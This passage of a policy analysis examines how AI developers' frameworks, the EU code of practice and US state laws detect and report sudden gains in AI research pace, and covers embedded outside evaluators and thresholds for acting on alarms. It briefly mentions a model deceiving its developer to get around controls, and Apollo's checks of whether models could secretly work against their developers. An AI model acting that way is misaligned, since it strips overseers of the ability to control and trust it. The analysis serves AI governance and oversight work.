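The OpenAI column describes the "critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, which a superhuman AI researcher would also meet. A lower level, "high", applies when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, and it requires stronger security. OpenAI's response at the critical level is the strongest in the table, but its measure of pace would trigger that response late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before OpenAI confirmed it, the company would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's trigger can take effect much earlier but leads to a much weaker response.

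Google DeepMind's alert level comes closest to the margin calculated above. The company intends it to flag a model that might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. This works only if the company updates its estimate of how much capabilities grow between tests, because a margin based on last year's pace will be too small if progress has since sped up.

### What the law requires

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit about forecasting. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. They also run lighter tests at set points during development, and leave a safety margin for gains in ability after the assessment.

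Under the code, a company may have to report a jump in capabilities even if it has caused no incident. The company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a model's abilities change enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. But the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside these duties, even though such models are the most likely to speed up further progress.

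California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

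SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" doesn't apply to a jump in ability alone. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or other serious harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that finds its research pace has doubled might include this in its next summary, but only if it identifies the change as a source of catastrophic risk in its own assessment.

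New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Because New York modelled the act on California's law, a harmless jump in capability is unlikely to count as an incident there either, but the duty to publish a safety framework probably also extends to internal use. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own alarm, but perhaps a year too late for anyone to respond to it.

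Even a 72-hour reporting deadline saves little time if the clock starts only after the five months it takes to detect and diagnose a change. A more useful rule would start the clock at the alarm. For example, if a company's capability index rose at 1.5 times the earlier rate for two successive models, the company could have 15 days to tell a regulator, whether or not it had found the cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

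Anthropic disclosed its decision publicly in a prospectus for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered* (Pearl, 2026) reported the decision six days after the disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and make the final decision, then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, but Anthropic doesn't have to send that version to any outside body with the power to act.

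Embedded evaluators could partly fill this gap. They are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in an essay on September 12, 2026, that also urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that encourages outside audits, but the accord is voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

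Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that METR's team of six could keep up with the volume of internal documents, and contrasted the team with the resident teams of examiners at large banks.

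OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This work is important, but it won't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

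The companies and evaluators have argued most about publication. Reuters reported, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, partly because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may disclose how such removals affect its conclusions.

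These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, but it removed nothing.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. One former employee said colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who hear about a sudden gain only through official channels will probably hear about it later than those who can also talk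 to staff.

A permanent team could save much of the 78 days that METR's investigation took, because it would already know the company's data when a warning came. A team working at several companies could also supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional commitments require. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But one protection under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make comparing companies harder.

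### Acting before the evidence is complete

How certain one has to be before acting depends on the downside of the action. If an alarm has probability p of being right, and the action has the same downside whether or not the alarm is right, the action is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than 1/p times as large as its downside. The first two probabilities below come from the earlier worked example on false alarms, and the third is an assumption.

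| Evidence that the pace has changed | Probability | Harm prevented must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm from public scores | 21% | 4.8 times the cost |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 38% | 2.6 times the cost |
| Confirmation from internal data | 90% | 1.1 times the cost |

A single public alarm can therefore justify minor, reversible steps, such as repeating the tests, informing a regulator in confidence or delaying wider internal use of the newest model by two weeks. Halting a large training run on that evidence would be hard to defend unless the potential harm were enormous, as it is in some scenarios for automated AI research. The response should become stronger as the evidence does, and a company can decide on the steps before any alarm, when it has no particular product to protect.

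The formula leaves out alarm fatigue, which is a reason to keep the first response small and to judge an alarm by whether it was reasonable at the time. Alarm fatigue is a weaker reason to wait, because in the time budget above, waiting for a full diagnosis at the doubled pace lets time horizons more than triple after the alarm.

Commercial secrecy is a better reason to limit what companies publish than what they report to a regulator. A company could send a regulator its growth rates, its forecasts and the evidence behind them without giving competitors anything to copy. The summaries California receives are already exempt from public-records requests. Companies would still have to trust the regulator's security, and the regulator would need staff who could interpret the data within days.

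A slowdown is the hardest step to agree on in advance, because how much a company loses by slowing down depends on what the others do. In June, Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). After METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety and security measures in a statement published by ETV Bharat. Neither statement specified what measurement would trigger a coordinated slowdown or who would check that companies had slowed down.
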